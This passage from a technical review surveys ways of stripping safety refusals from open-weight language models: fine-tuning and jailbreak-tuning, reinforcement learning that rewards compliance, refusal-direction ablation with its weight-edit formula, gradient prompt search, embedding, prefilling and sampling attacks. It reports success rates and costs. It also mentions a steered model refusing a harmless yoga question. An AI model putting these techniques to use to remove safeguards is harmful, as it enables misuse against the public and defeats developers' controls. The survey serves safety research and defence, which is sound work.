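The location of the change suggests a possible cause. The model computes the first word of its answer at that last formatting token, so every training example alters the computation there. In a harmless dataset, almost every example is a request that gets an answer. Nothing in the loss rewards keeping the tendency to refuse, most of which lies in the choice of the first word. It is less clear why maths problems and exam questions usually do so little damage.

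People who customise models in good faith therefore can't rely on the original developer's safety tests. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose makers trust the original alignment and never check it again. Makers need to test the exact version they intend to use, because results from one customised version may not hold for another. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, the share of harmful requests the model answered typically varied by 5 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 26.

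They can also mix examples of refusals into their data, though an attacker would leave these out. In the 2023 experiments, adding refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 32% to about 20%, still well above its original rate.

### Jailbreak-tuning

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples that contained a jailbreak, which made the model especially susceptible to it. They then used the same jailbreak when they asked the model their questions.

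The StrongREJECT test scores an answer 0 if the model refuses and up to 1 if the answer is specific and convincing. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning brought models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, close to the maximum score. Ordinary training on harmful examples brought GPT-4o to only about 0.35, but adding even an innocent request about writing style to the examples, and later to the questions, brought it to 0.7 or more. Several strong jailbreaks used as prompts without training scored below 0.6 on every model.

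Fine-tuning through a company's service cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours, while a run on an open-weight model took about 15 minutes. Three of four OpenAI models scored about as well on MMLU as they had before fine-tuning, and the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored lower.

Murphy and colleagues can't fully explain why adding a jailbreak helps so much. They found that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in training. This suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit some of the same weaknesses, though the comparison covered few jailbreaks.

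Jailbreak-tuning has a much smaller advantage when the weights are open. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) compared nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 training configurations for each model and attack, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. The scores therefore reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve by picking the best of many attempts.

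Jailbreak-tuning did best on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. But plain training on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with an adapter. The large gains that Murphy and colleagues saw on hosted models came mostly from runs in which they had to disguise the harmful examples to get past the companies' data checks. Someone with the weights faces no such checks, so simple fine-tuning already achieves most of what is possible.

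When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for the most harmful-looking answers, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. A model in that state complies with almost any request but is much less able to help. With the limit in place, at least one attack still scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models, including five with added defences against tampering.

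In a smaller set of trials, the larger models were no safer than the smaller ones. After training with an adapter, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 against 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 against 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Li and colleagues tested a wider mix of fine-tuning attacks and found that success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise steadily with size.

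### Reinforcement learning

All the attacks so far train the model to imitate written answers. Reinforcement learning needs no written answers, only a way to score what the model itself produces. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that developers normally use to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a second model gives each one a score rᵢ. Training then compares each score with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

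Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes an answer more likely if its value is positive, meaning that it scored better than its group. Developers can use this method to improve a model's mathematics by rewarding correct solutions, but here the researchers rewarded compliance with harmful requests. They also added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which discourages changes that don't increase the reward and so helps preserve general ability.

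They tested the method on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In the most extreme case, they trained on a single prompt about a fairly mild subject, without an example answer. This raised the share of requests that gpt-oss-20b answered from 13% to 93% on a benchmark covering 44 categories of harm. The loss of refusals spread to subjects unrelated to the prompt, which fits the finding of Joad and colleagues that different kinds of refusal largely share one control.

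Models that complied more often did not always give good answers. The same version of gpt-oss-20b answered 94% of the requests in another benchmark but scored 46% on StrongREJECT, which also measures the quality of the answers. Training on a larger set of prompts raised the StrongREJECT score to 61%. Directional ablation, which removes refusal by editing the weights without training, reached 98% on the first benchmark but only 18% on StrongREJECT.

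Across the 15 models, general ability usually stayed within a few per cent of the original, but some individual scores changed more. In gpt-oss-20b, single-prompt training lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 0.69 to 0.59, while the score on maths problems rose slightly.

The method mainly reduces the data an attacker needs. The attacker doesn't have to write or find harmful answers, but the computation isn't negligible even with a single prompt, because the method requires generating many answers and having another model score them.

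Russinovich and colleagues also asked a Gemma model to rate how harmful 100 requests were, on a scale from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 7.97 before single-prompt training to 5.96 after it, and the model rated 93% of the requests as less harmful than before. They take this as a sign that the training changed the model's internal notion of harm, whereas Cao and colleagues found the distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact. The two findings may be compatible, because a rating is itself an answer and could fall because of changes late in the computation even if the earlier signal survived. Rewarding harmful answers may also alter a model more deeply than training on harmless examples does. Applying a fixed classifier to models trained with a single prompt would help settle the question.

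### Teaching a new harmful skill

The attacks described so far only unlock knowledge a model already has. Yang and colleagues trained their models on 100 answers totaling about 17,000 words, and none of the answers dealt with the three subjects of the test questions. The altered models still answered nearly all of those questions, so they must have drawn on knowledge from pretraining.

If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it. Russinovich and colleagues applied their method to a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that its developers had trained for safety, using only prompts about sexual content. The share of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that a language model already has broad knowledge of the topics it refuses, whereas the image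 model may never have learned some of the harmful concepts well and would have to learn them from new data.

Casper and colleagues (2026) report that open-weight models resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples if developers kept harmful material out of their pretraining data. A handful of examples is enough to remove refusals, so teaching a model the missing material evidently takes more training. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Filtering the pretraining data therefore increases the amount of fine-tuning and data needed, but published work gives no general figure for the increase.

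An attacker without expertise may not be able to tell whether the training data is correct. Russinovich makes a related point in defining the limits of his own defence, which is that an attacker who already has verified hazardous information has what the defence is meant to withhold. But an expert who wants to help others could train the model once and publish the file, and people with no expertise could then use it. This is one reason OpenAI itself trained gpt-oss for harmful skills before releasing it, to see how far an attacker could get.

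It is also still hard to measure how capable a model is once it stops refusing. StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is direct and detailed but, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, not whether it is correct or complete. MMLU and similar benchmarks test correctness, but on harmless questions. A test of serious harmful skills could serve as a set of instructions if made public, so researchers would have to develop and run it under controlled conditions.

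## Removing refusals through the model's activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in the model's activations and then removed what they found. Their method needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. By contrast, someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing doesn't need to know how it refuses, because training finds a change that works.

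### Finding the refusal direction

The residual stream in Llama 3 8B holds 4,096 numbers for each token, which together define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Earlier research had found that many concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, correspond to directions in such a space. The further a point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

To look for a direction of this kind for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream h at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer, averaged it over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

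r = mean of h over harmful instructions − mean of h over harmless instructions

Averaging cancels much of what varies between requests, such as their subject, and the subtraction cancels what the two groups share. The calculation gives one candidate for each pair of layer and formatting token. The researchers tested the candidates on more instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

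The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the vector's effect, and the researchers acknowledge that the vector could represent something else, such as harm or danger. Later work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that it more likely represents refusal, since they found that activations after the instruction mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the activations' component along this direction at every layer and token, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers.

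They also ran the reverse test, adding r to the activations at a single layer while the models processed harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two tests are much stronger evidence than a difference between averages, because they show that changing this one component changes what the model does.

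Some prompt-based attacks seem to act on the same component. The researchers took a string of odd-looking text that an earlier search had found to stop refusals, and appended it to harmful requests given to Qwen 1.8B. The component along r fell to about its level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. They tested only one string on one model.

### The projection and the weight edit

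To remove a direction, first scale r to length 1. The dot product r·h then measures how far h extends along r, and subtracting that amount of r leaves the rest of h:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10). Then r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and r(r·h) = (6.6, 8.8). Subtracting this from h gives h′ = (−1.6, 1.2). The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

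In this example, h loses most of its length because it loses one of its two dimensions. The residual stream in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and loses only one, which helps explain why the model can still do nearly everything else.

This operation, called directional ablation, removes each activation's entire component along r, whatever its size. Subtracting a fixed amount is cruder. Subtracting 11 units of r from every activation would have the same effect on h above, but it would change a harmless request's component from 1 to −10, a value that may never have occurred in training. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed the model's ordinary predictions less than methods that add or subtract a fixed vector.

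The same result can come from a change to the weights. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the last matrix in a feed-forward network. The edit is

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

where rᵀW is the row of numbers that determines how much W writes along r for any input. The edited matrix turns an input x into

W′x = Wx − r(r·Wx)

which is the projection applied to the matrix's output. The residual stream is the sum of everything the model writes to it. If no matrix writes anything along r, the sum has no component along r either. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing every such matrix is equivalent to projecting the activations during a run.

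The edit changes each matrix by a rank-one matrix, while the adapter in the earlier fine-tuning example had rank 8. It is also consistent with the finding by Wei and colleagues that removing a few components per matrix disabled much of Llama 2's refusal, although they found those components differently.

### Temporary steering and permanent edits

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

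h̃ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. The reverse test on harmless instructions was an example of steering. Software makes the addition at each token and leaves the file of weights unchanged. If the user switches that software off, the model behaves as it did before, and anyone else who loads the file gets the original model. The user can also change the strength from one request to the next. Ablation is also temporary when software removes the direction from the activations instead of editing the weights.

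The weight edit is saved in the model file, so it persists in every copy. It works in ordinary software and adds no computation. Nobody can undo it from the edited file alone, because the projection erases rᵀW and many different original matrices would give the same result. The developer's original release is still available to download. Such an edit is popularly called abliteration. According to Russinovich, edited versions of almost every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release.

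### How well it works

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to between 75% and 84% of them. The results for Llama 2 depended on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The 70-billion-parameter version answered 4.4% of the requests with its default system prompt and 62.9% without it. The 62.9% rate is the relevant one for open weights, because whoever runs the model decides whether to include a system prompt.

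Removing refusals changed general ability little. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of academic knowledge, science and mathematics changed by −1.4 to +1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. The researchers note that its questions cover subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

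The edit cost less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The cheapest fine-tuning costs no more, but ablation requires less data. It needs a few hundred requests, while fine-tuning in the usual way also needs harmful answers to learn from. Arditi and colleagues argued that their method made misuse only marginally easier because people could already fine-tune the same models.

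Ablation can also leave a model willing but not very useful, as the low StrongREJECT score of the ablated gpt-oss-20b showed.

### One direction or several

The title of the 2024 paper "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" makes a stronger claim than its experiments can support. The experiments show that removing one direction from the activations of 13 models is enough to stop most refusals, but other directions might work as well. The paper describes itself as an existence proof and says its method of finding the direction is probably not the best.

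Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to find refusal directions. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted r until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it changed little else. The resulting directions had fewer side effects. Across seven models, removing them lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than removing the difference between averages, so part of the damage in the original experiments came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

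The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that work. They searched for perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

controls refusal. These combinations form a concept cone. With N = 2, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two arrows at right angles. Negative values of λ are excluded because they would push against refusal instead of towards it.

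Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cones worked poorly, though performance declined more slowly in larger Qwen models. This may be because larger models have a wider residual stream, which leaves more room for separate directions. The stream has 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

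A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that several directions affect, even if those directions are perpendicular. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v leaves r·h unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers transform the altered activations non-linearly. In the experiments, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

The researchers therefore set a stricter condition, under which removing either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that met it and still controlled refusal, although each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate kept rising as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original single direction. This is good evidence that refusal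 in that model has more than one part. However, the search trained every direction towards the same example answers, which may have kept it from finding mechanisms that differ more.

Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, grouped by the reason for refusing. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Strengthening any of them made the models refuse more requests of every kind, but the wording of the refusals differed. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that stressed that the model was not human.

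Removing directions gave less uniform results. The researchers removed one direction at a time and tested the models on a common pool of requests they had refused. In 26 of 33 combinations of model and direction, fewer than 20% of the refusals disappeared. But removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 69.5% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 87.1% in an early Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

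The likely explanation is that different kinds of refusal share a component, and averaging over several kinds isolates it better than averaging over one. Joad and colleagues found support for this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a larger set of simpler features. A few features were active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one subject or style.

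These results revise the explanation of how models represent refusal, but they affect the risk less, because removing one well-chosen direction still disables most refusals.

### Whether newer models resist

Results from 2024 might not hold for current models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested four pairs of older and newer models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and one smaller pair. On the larger models, it compared three ways of removing refusal directions with a newer method that optimises the change to the weights without estimating a direction. Another language model judged how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

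| Newer model of each larger pair | Refused before editing | After three direction-based edits | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 14.0% to 74.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 40.4% to 90.1% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 41.7% to 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 73.6% | 4.0% to 28.5% | 4.2% |

After the direction-based edits, the newer models' refusal rates averaged between 1 point lower and 37 points higher than their predecessors'. Among the larger pairs, only Olmo's 37-point increase clearly exceeded the variation expected between repeated runs. Gemma's increase came entirely from requests for malicious code, and after editing, the newer model refused fewer of the other requests than the older one did. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than its predecessor before editing but about the same amount afterwards, so training it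 to refuse more had not made its refusals harder to remove.

A model that resists one kind of edit may be vulnerable to another, as Gemma 4 was. The results also depend on how much effort goes into the edit. Of eight edited models already published by others, four refused less than the study's best version of the same model. The published version of Qwen3.8 had a refusal rate of 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for the study's version, and its average ability was within a point of the original model's. The optimised method was run only once per model, so its individual results are uncertain.

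Where resistance did increase, the cause is unclear. Safety training might have spread refusal over more directions, but a difference in architecture could also weaken an edit, and later layers may partly compensate for a missing component. The study did not separate these explanations. (None of the models was one that its developer had specially protected against ablation.)

### A model with 320 billion parameters

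Most of this research used models small enough for a single GPU. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, September 2026) tested the method on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Its feed-forward layers consist of many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token, so about 18 billion parameters are active at a time.

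The researchers computed a single direction from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions and removed it from the weights. They then used a language model from another developer to classify each answer as a refusal or not.

| Benchmark | Refused before | Refused after | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 97% | 8% | 89 |
| AdvBench | 97% | 13% | 84 |
| JailbreakBench | 94% | 15% | 79 |
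| HarmBench | 92% | 17% | 75 |
| StrongREJECT | 99% | 38% | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 51% | 10% | 41 |

The smallest reduction, 41 points, was on ForbiddenQuestions, because the original model already answered about half of them. The edit still removed roughly four fifths of the refusals on that benchmark. It was least effective on SimpleSafetyTests, where nearly half of the refusals remained.

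The researchers had used all the AdvBench requests in this test to compute the direction, but the results were similar on other AdvBench requests they had not used. To check whether any change of this size would have the same effect, they also removed a random direction perpendicular to the first. They tried only one such direction, and removing it left refusals almost unchanged.

Shi and colleagues detected no loss of ability on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, with no score changing by more than 1 point. But the tests were samples of 150 to 500 questions, and the MMLU result is compatible with a drop of up to 3.7 points. They also counted refusals without grading the harmful answers, even on requests from StrongREJECT, so their results don't measure how useful those answers were.

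The remaining refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. On StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods and services. On HarmBench, it refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and 3 of 19 about chemical and biological subjects. The numbers in each category are small, but they suggest that the edited model would seldom refuse to help with technical crimes.

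Removing new sets of directions, computed only from requests about violence, sex and hate, did not eliminate the remaining refusals. The researchers removed between 1 and 12 directions at a time, and the model still refused between 20% and 47% of 73 other requests about these subjects. Removing more directions did not steadily lower the rate, and with the larger sets the model more often reached the length limit before finishing its answer. Nobody yet knows why these refusals persist, or whether another kind of edit would remove them.

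The study covers one model, and no human checked the judgements. The researchers work for Continuum AI, a company whose OrcaRouter research programme studies which protections can be enforced in a model's weights and which need controls in the surrounding infrastructure. The company had already published the edited model under the name OrcaRouter, so it has an interest in the subject. Because the model is public, others can test its behaviour, although the researchers withheld the code for the edit.

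### Side effects of harmless steering

Developers also use steering for ordinary purposes, since it is quicker and cheaper than retraining. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects safety when a developer steers a model to make it more useful and attackers can only send it prompts.

One steering vector, meant to make models more compliant, came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. Another, meant to produce answers in the structured data format JSON, came from the difference between prompts with and without a request for that format. Both had the intended effect. For example, JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from Llama 2 7B from 61% to 74%.

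But the models also became less safe. With compliance steering and no special prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 38.5% of 400 harmful requests, up from 2%. JSON steering, which has no obvious connection with safety, raised the rate for Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. The success rate of an automated search for jailbreaks against Llama 2 7B also rose, from 77% to 95% with compliance steering and to 89% with JSON steering.

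Xiong and colleagues found that steering most changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, which are the ones shallow safety alignment mainly affects. For example, an answer that has to begin as JSON can't begin with "I cannot". They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that about 60% of the harmful requests moved into the region of harmless ones under either kind of steering. Such a plot distorts distances between points, so this is weaker evidence than the change in token probabilities.

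A harmless vector can do this by lowering the activation's component along the refusal direction r. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes that component from r·h to r·h + α(r·v). In the two-dimensional example above, r·h was 11. If v = (1, −2), then r·v = −1, so adding v with a strength of 5 lowers the component to 6. Even if the developer chose v for some other purpose, adding it removes part of the component that ablation would remove entirely.

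*Steering Externalities* covers only three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) extends the result to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the most striking case, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with simple jailbreaks. The effect was related to the overlap between the steering vector v and the refusal direction r. Removing this overlap, by replacing v with v − r(r·v), consistently reduced the effect.

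This is the same projection that attackers use, but applied to the steering vector to protect refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a variant that learns which part of a steering vector harms safety, rather than assuming it is the part along the refusal direction, and removes that part while keeping the vector useful. In early tests, Xiong and colleagues reduced the risk by including harmful requests in the data they used to compute the vector. They recommend that developers test the steered model for safety before release and whenever they change the vector or its strength.

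## Attacks that use gradients and control over text generation

Someone who has a model's weights can get harmful answers from it without fine-tuning it or editing the weights. Unlike a user in a chat window, they can compute gradients with respect to the input, feed the model vectors that correspond to no text, write the start of its answer, and decide how the software picks each token.

### Searching for a prompt with gradients

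Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for jailbreaks. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a short string of tokens s to a harmful request x. It then changes the string step by step to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen compliant opening y*. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

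L(s) = −log p(y* | x, s) = −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | x, s, y*₍<t₎)

If the probability of the opening rises from one in a million to one in ten, the loss falls from 13.8 to 2.3. It would reach zero if the model were certain to produce the opening.

The method optimizes only for the opening of the answer because a request has many possible harmful answers, and a string that forced one of them would be useless for other requests. Since safety alignment is shallow, the rest of the answer usually follows from the opening. But optimizing for a single compliant word is not enough, because a string could produce that word by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Zou and colleagues therefore chose openings that restate the request.

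The search is hard because text comes in whole tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a string of 20 tokens allows about 640,000 different one-token changes, and testing each one means running the model. Gradients give a rough estimate for all of them at once. Let E_v be the embedding of token v, the vector that the model puts in the token's place, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. Replacing the current token u with v then changes the loss by approximately

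ΔL ≈ gᵢ · (E_v − E_u)

One backward pass through the model yields gᵢ for every position, and the remaining multiplications take little compute. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large change, so GCG uses the estimate only to choose a few hundred promising candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate, keeps the best and repeats the process. This takes about a thousandth of the runs needed to test every change.

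GCG succeeded on 99% of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna 7B, an early chat model, and on 56% of those to Llama 2 7B Chat when it optimised a separate string for each request. Zou and colleagues also optimised one string on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. An older gradient method, which considers changes at only one position per step, reached 35% on Llama 2.

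Results on other models vary widely. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran GCG directly on Llama 2 13B Chat and raised the share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. A compliant opening also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, even when it restates the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a string optimised on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made them comply, but on unrelated subjects such as fitness. The Qwen models' average StrongREJECT scores stayed below 0.05, compared with 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

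*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that judging attacks by the opening words of the response greatly overstated their success. The attacks also succeeded less often on larger models, but the three models tested came from three different developers, so they differed in more than size.

A poor result for GCG doesn't show that a model resists gradient search, because better algorithms keep appearing. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents designed and tested new search algorithms, starting from a library of 33 existing ones. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI built to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 hazardous requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm using the same amount of computation. Most of the improvement came from recombining and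 tuning known methods.

### Inputs that match no text

Someone who runs the model can skip the step that turns tokens into embeddings and supply any vectors they like. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended a few such vectors e to the embeddings of a harmful request and adjusted them by gradient descent, again to make a compliant opening y* more likely:

e ← e − α · sign(∇ₑ L(x, e, y*))

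Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of change for each number. This attack changes the residual stream's starting state at the added positions, while activation steering changes the stream partway through the model.

The advantage over text follows from a simple inequality. Every string of n tokens corresponds to n embeddings, but most sets of n vectors correspond to no string. In a model whose vectors hold d numbers, and with V as the vocabulary,

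min over e in ℝⁿˣᵈ of L(e) ≤ min over s in Vⁿ of L(E_s)

The best embedding attack is therefore at least as good, by this loss, as the best text attack of the same length. It is also much easier to find, because GCG has to swap tokens and test each swap, while an embedding attack can adjust all its vectors slightly at every step.

The inequality concerns the probability of the opening, not the quality of the answer, and lowering the loss further doesn't always make the attack more successful. Schwinn and colleagues found that vectors from the end of the optimisation worked less well than earlier ones. When they optimised one set of vectors for many requests to Vicuna, adding more vectors lowered the final success rate from 87.1% to 71.2%.

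Even so, the attack worked on all four 7-billion-parameter models tested. With vectors optimised for each request, the success rate was 100% on three models and at least 99.4% on Vicuna. These figures count a request as answered if any attempt during the optimisation produced a response without stock refusal phrases. Vectors optimised on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the other half. The attack needed less computation than fine-tuning Llama 2 to stop refusing, and it succeeded at least as often.

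Che and colleagues' tests of unlearning included embedding attacks and attacks that perturb activations in later layers. Both needed less computation than the best prompt searches. Models that were more vulnerable to them also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, so developers of closed models can use these methods internally to look for weaknesses that a prompt might exploit. Outsiders can't use them against a hosted model, because its interface accepts text and the optimised vectors have no text equivalent.

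### Writing the start of the answer

GCG and embedding attacks are both designed to make the model likely to begin its response with a compliant opening. Anyone who runs the model can instead write that opening into the response directly, which is called prefilling and requires no gradients and almost no extra computation.

How well this works depends on what the user writes. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same short, general opening for every request. The attack success rate rose only from 13% to 20%, from 5% to 10% and from 7% to 11% on three benchmarks. Smaller models were more susceptible. On the first benchmark, the rate rose from 15% to 30% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and from 16% to 37% for one with 3 billion.

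Kuo and colleagues got these increases with an opening that only expressed willingness to help. The effect looks larger in Zhang and colleagues' work, where 25 tokens of a harmful answer removed most refusals in several models.

A much larger experiment supports this explanation. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models. It used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attempt as successful only if two grading models both rated the answer as strongly helpful. Across six large recent models, openings that expressed general willingness succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average. Openings that also named the subject of the request reached 47.1%, and the most effective kind reached 73.7%.

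An attacker can also try many openings. When the researchers tried five versions of each of the 23 kinds, at least one attempt succeeded on nearly every request for most of the models. Some of this success comes from repetition. DeepSeek R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests when the researchers asked each one 115 times without prefilling. Other models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, refused far more consistently until the researchers added an opening. In most model families, larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones.

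Reasoning models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. When Struppek and colleagues placed the opening at the start of the reasoning, several models wrote detailed harmful content there and then refused in the final answer. A company that hosts a model can hide the reasoning from its users, but a person who runs the weights can read all of it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more resistant, and openings in its reasoning worked on only 25% of requests. Making the model skip its reasoning raised this to at least 99%, but also made it less capable. Its score on a set of maths problems, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 points with almost every kind of opening. An opening written specifically for this model worked on 92.2% of requests and lowered the maths score by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the six large models. The best general-purpose opening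 worked on about 32% of requests, and one written for the model worked on 54.8%.

Struppek and colleagues also compared the harmful answers they got by prefilling with those from abliterated versions of the same models, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge preferred the prefilling answers in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it preferred the abliterated versions' answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, and their requests needed little technical reasoning.

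The person running a model also writes its prompt and can combine a malicious system prompt with prefilling. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that this combination substantially increased harmful responses from open-weight models, including some that their developers had tried to make tamper-resistant.

### Choosing how the model picks its tokens

One common setting for picking tokens is the temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

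pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If the first word of a refusal is 1,000 times as likely as the first word of a compliant answer at a temperature of 1, it is about 32 times as likely at a temperature of 2, because doubling the temperature reduces the ratio to its square root. High temperatures used to produce gibberish, but newer sampling methods keep the text coherent by discarding the least likely tokens.

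The user can also ask again. If a model complies with probability q on each try, the chance of at least one compliant answer in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a harmful request on each independent try, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 tries is 63%. A hosting company may notice a customer who sends the same harmful request a hundred times, but someone running the model themselves can do this unobserved.

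In the tests by Qi and colleagues, repeated sampling with varied settings often got harmful answers from Llama 2. Temperature alone has a smaller effect on newer models. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model first answered every prompt by always picking the most likely token, to establish which prompts it refused. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of those refusals remained. But with ten tries per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. These responses were not necessarily harmful, and some of the prompts were harmless ones that the model had refused by mistake.

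As a remedy, Howard and colleagues propose that the software first check whether the model would refuse when picking the most likely tokens and, if so, return that refusal. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%. As with other external safeguards, a person who runs the weights can leave the check out.

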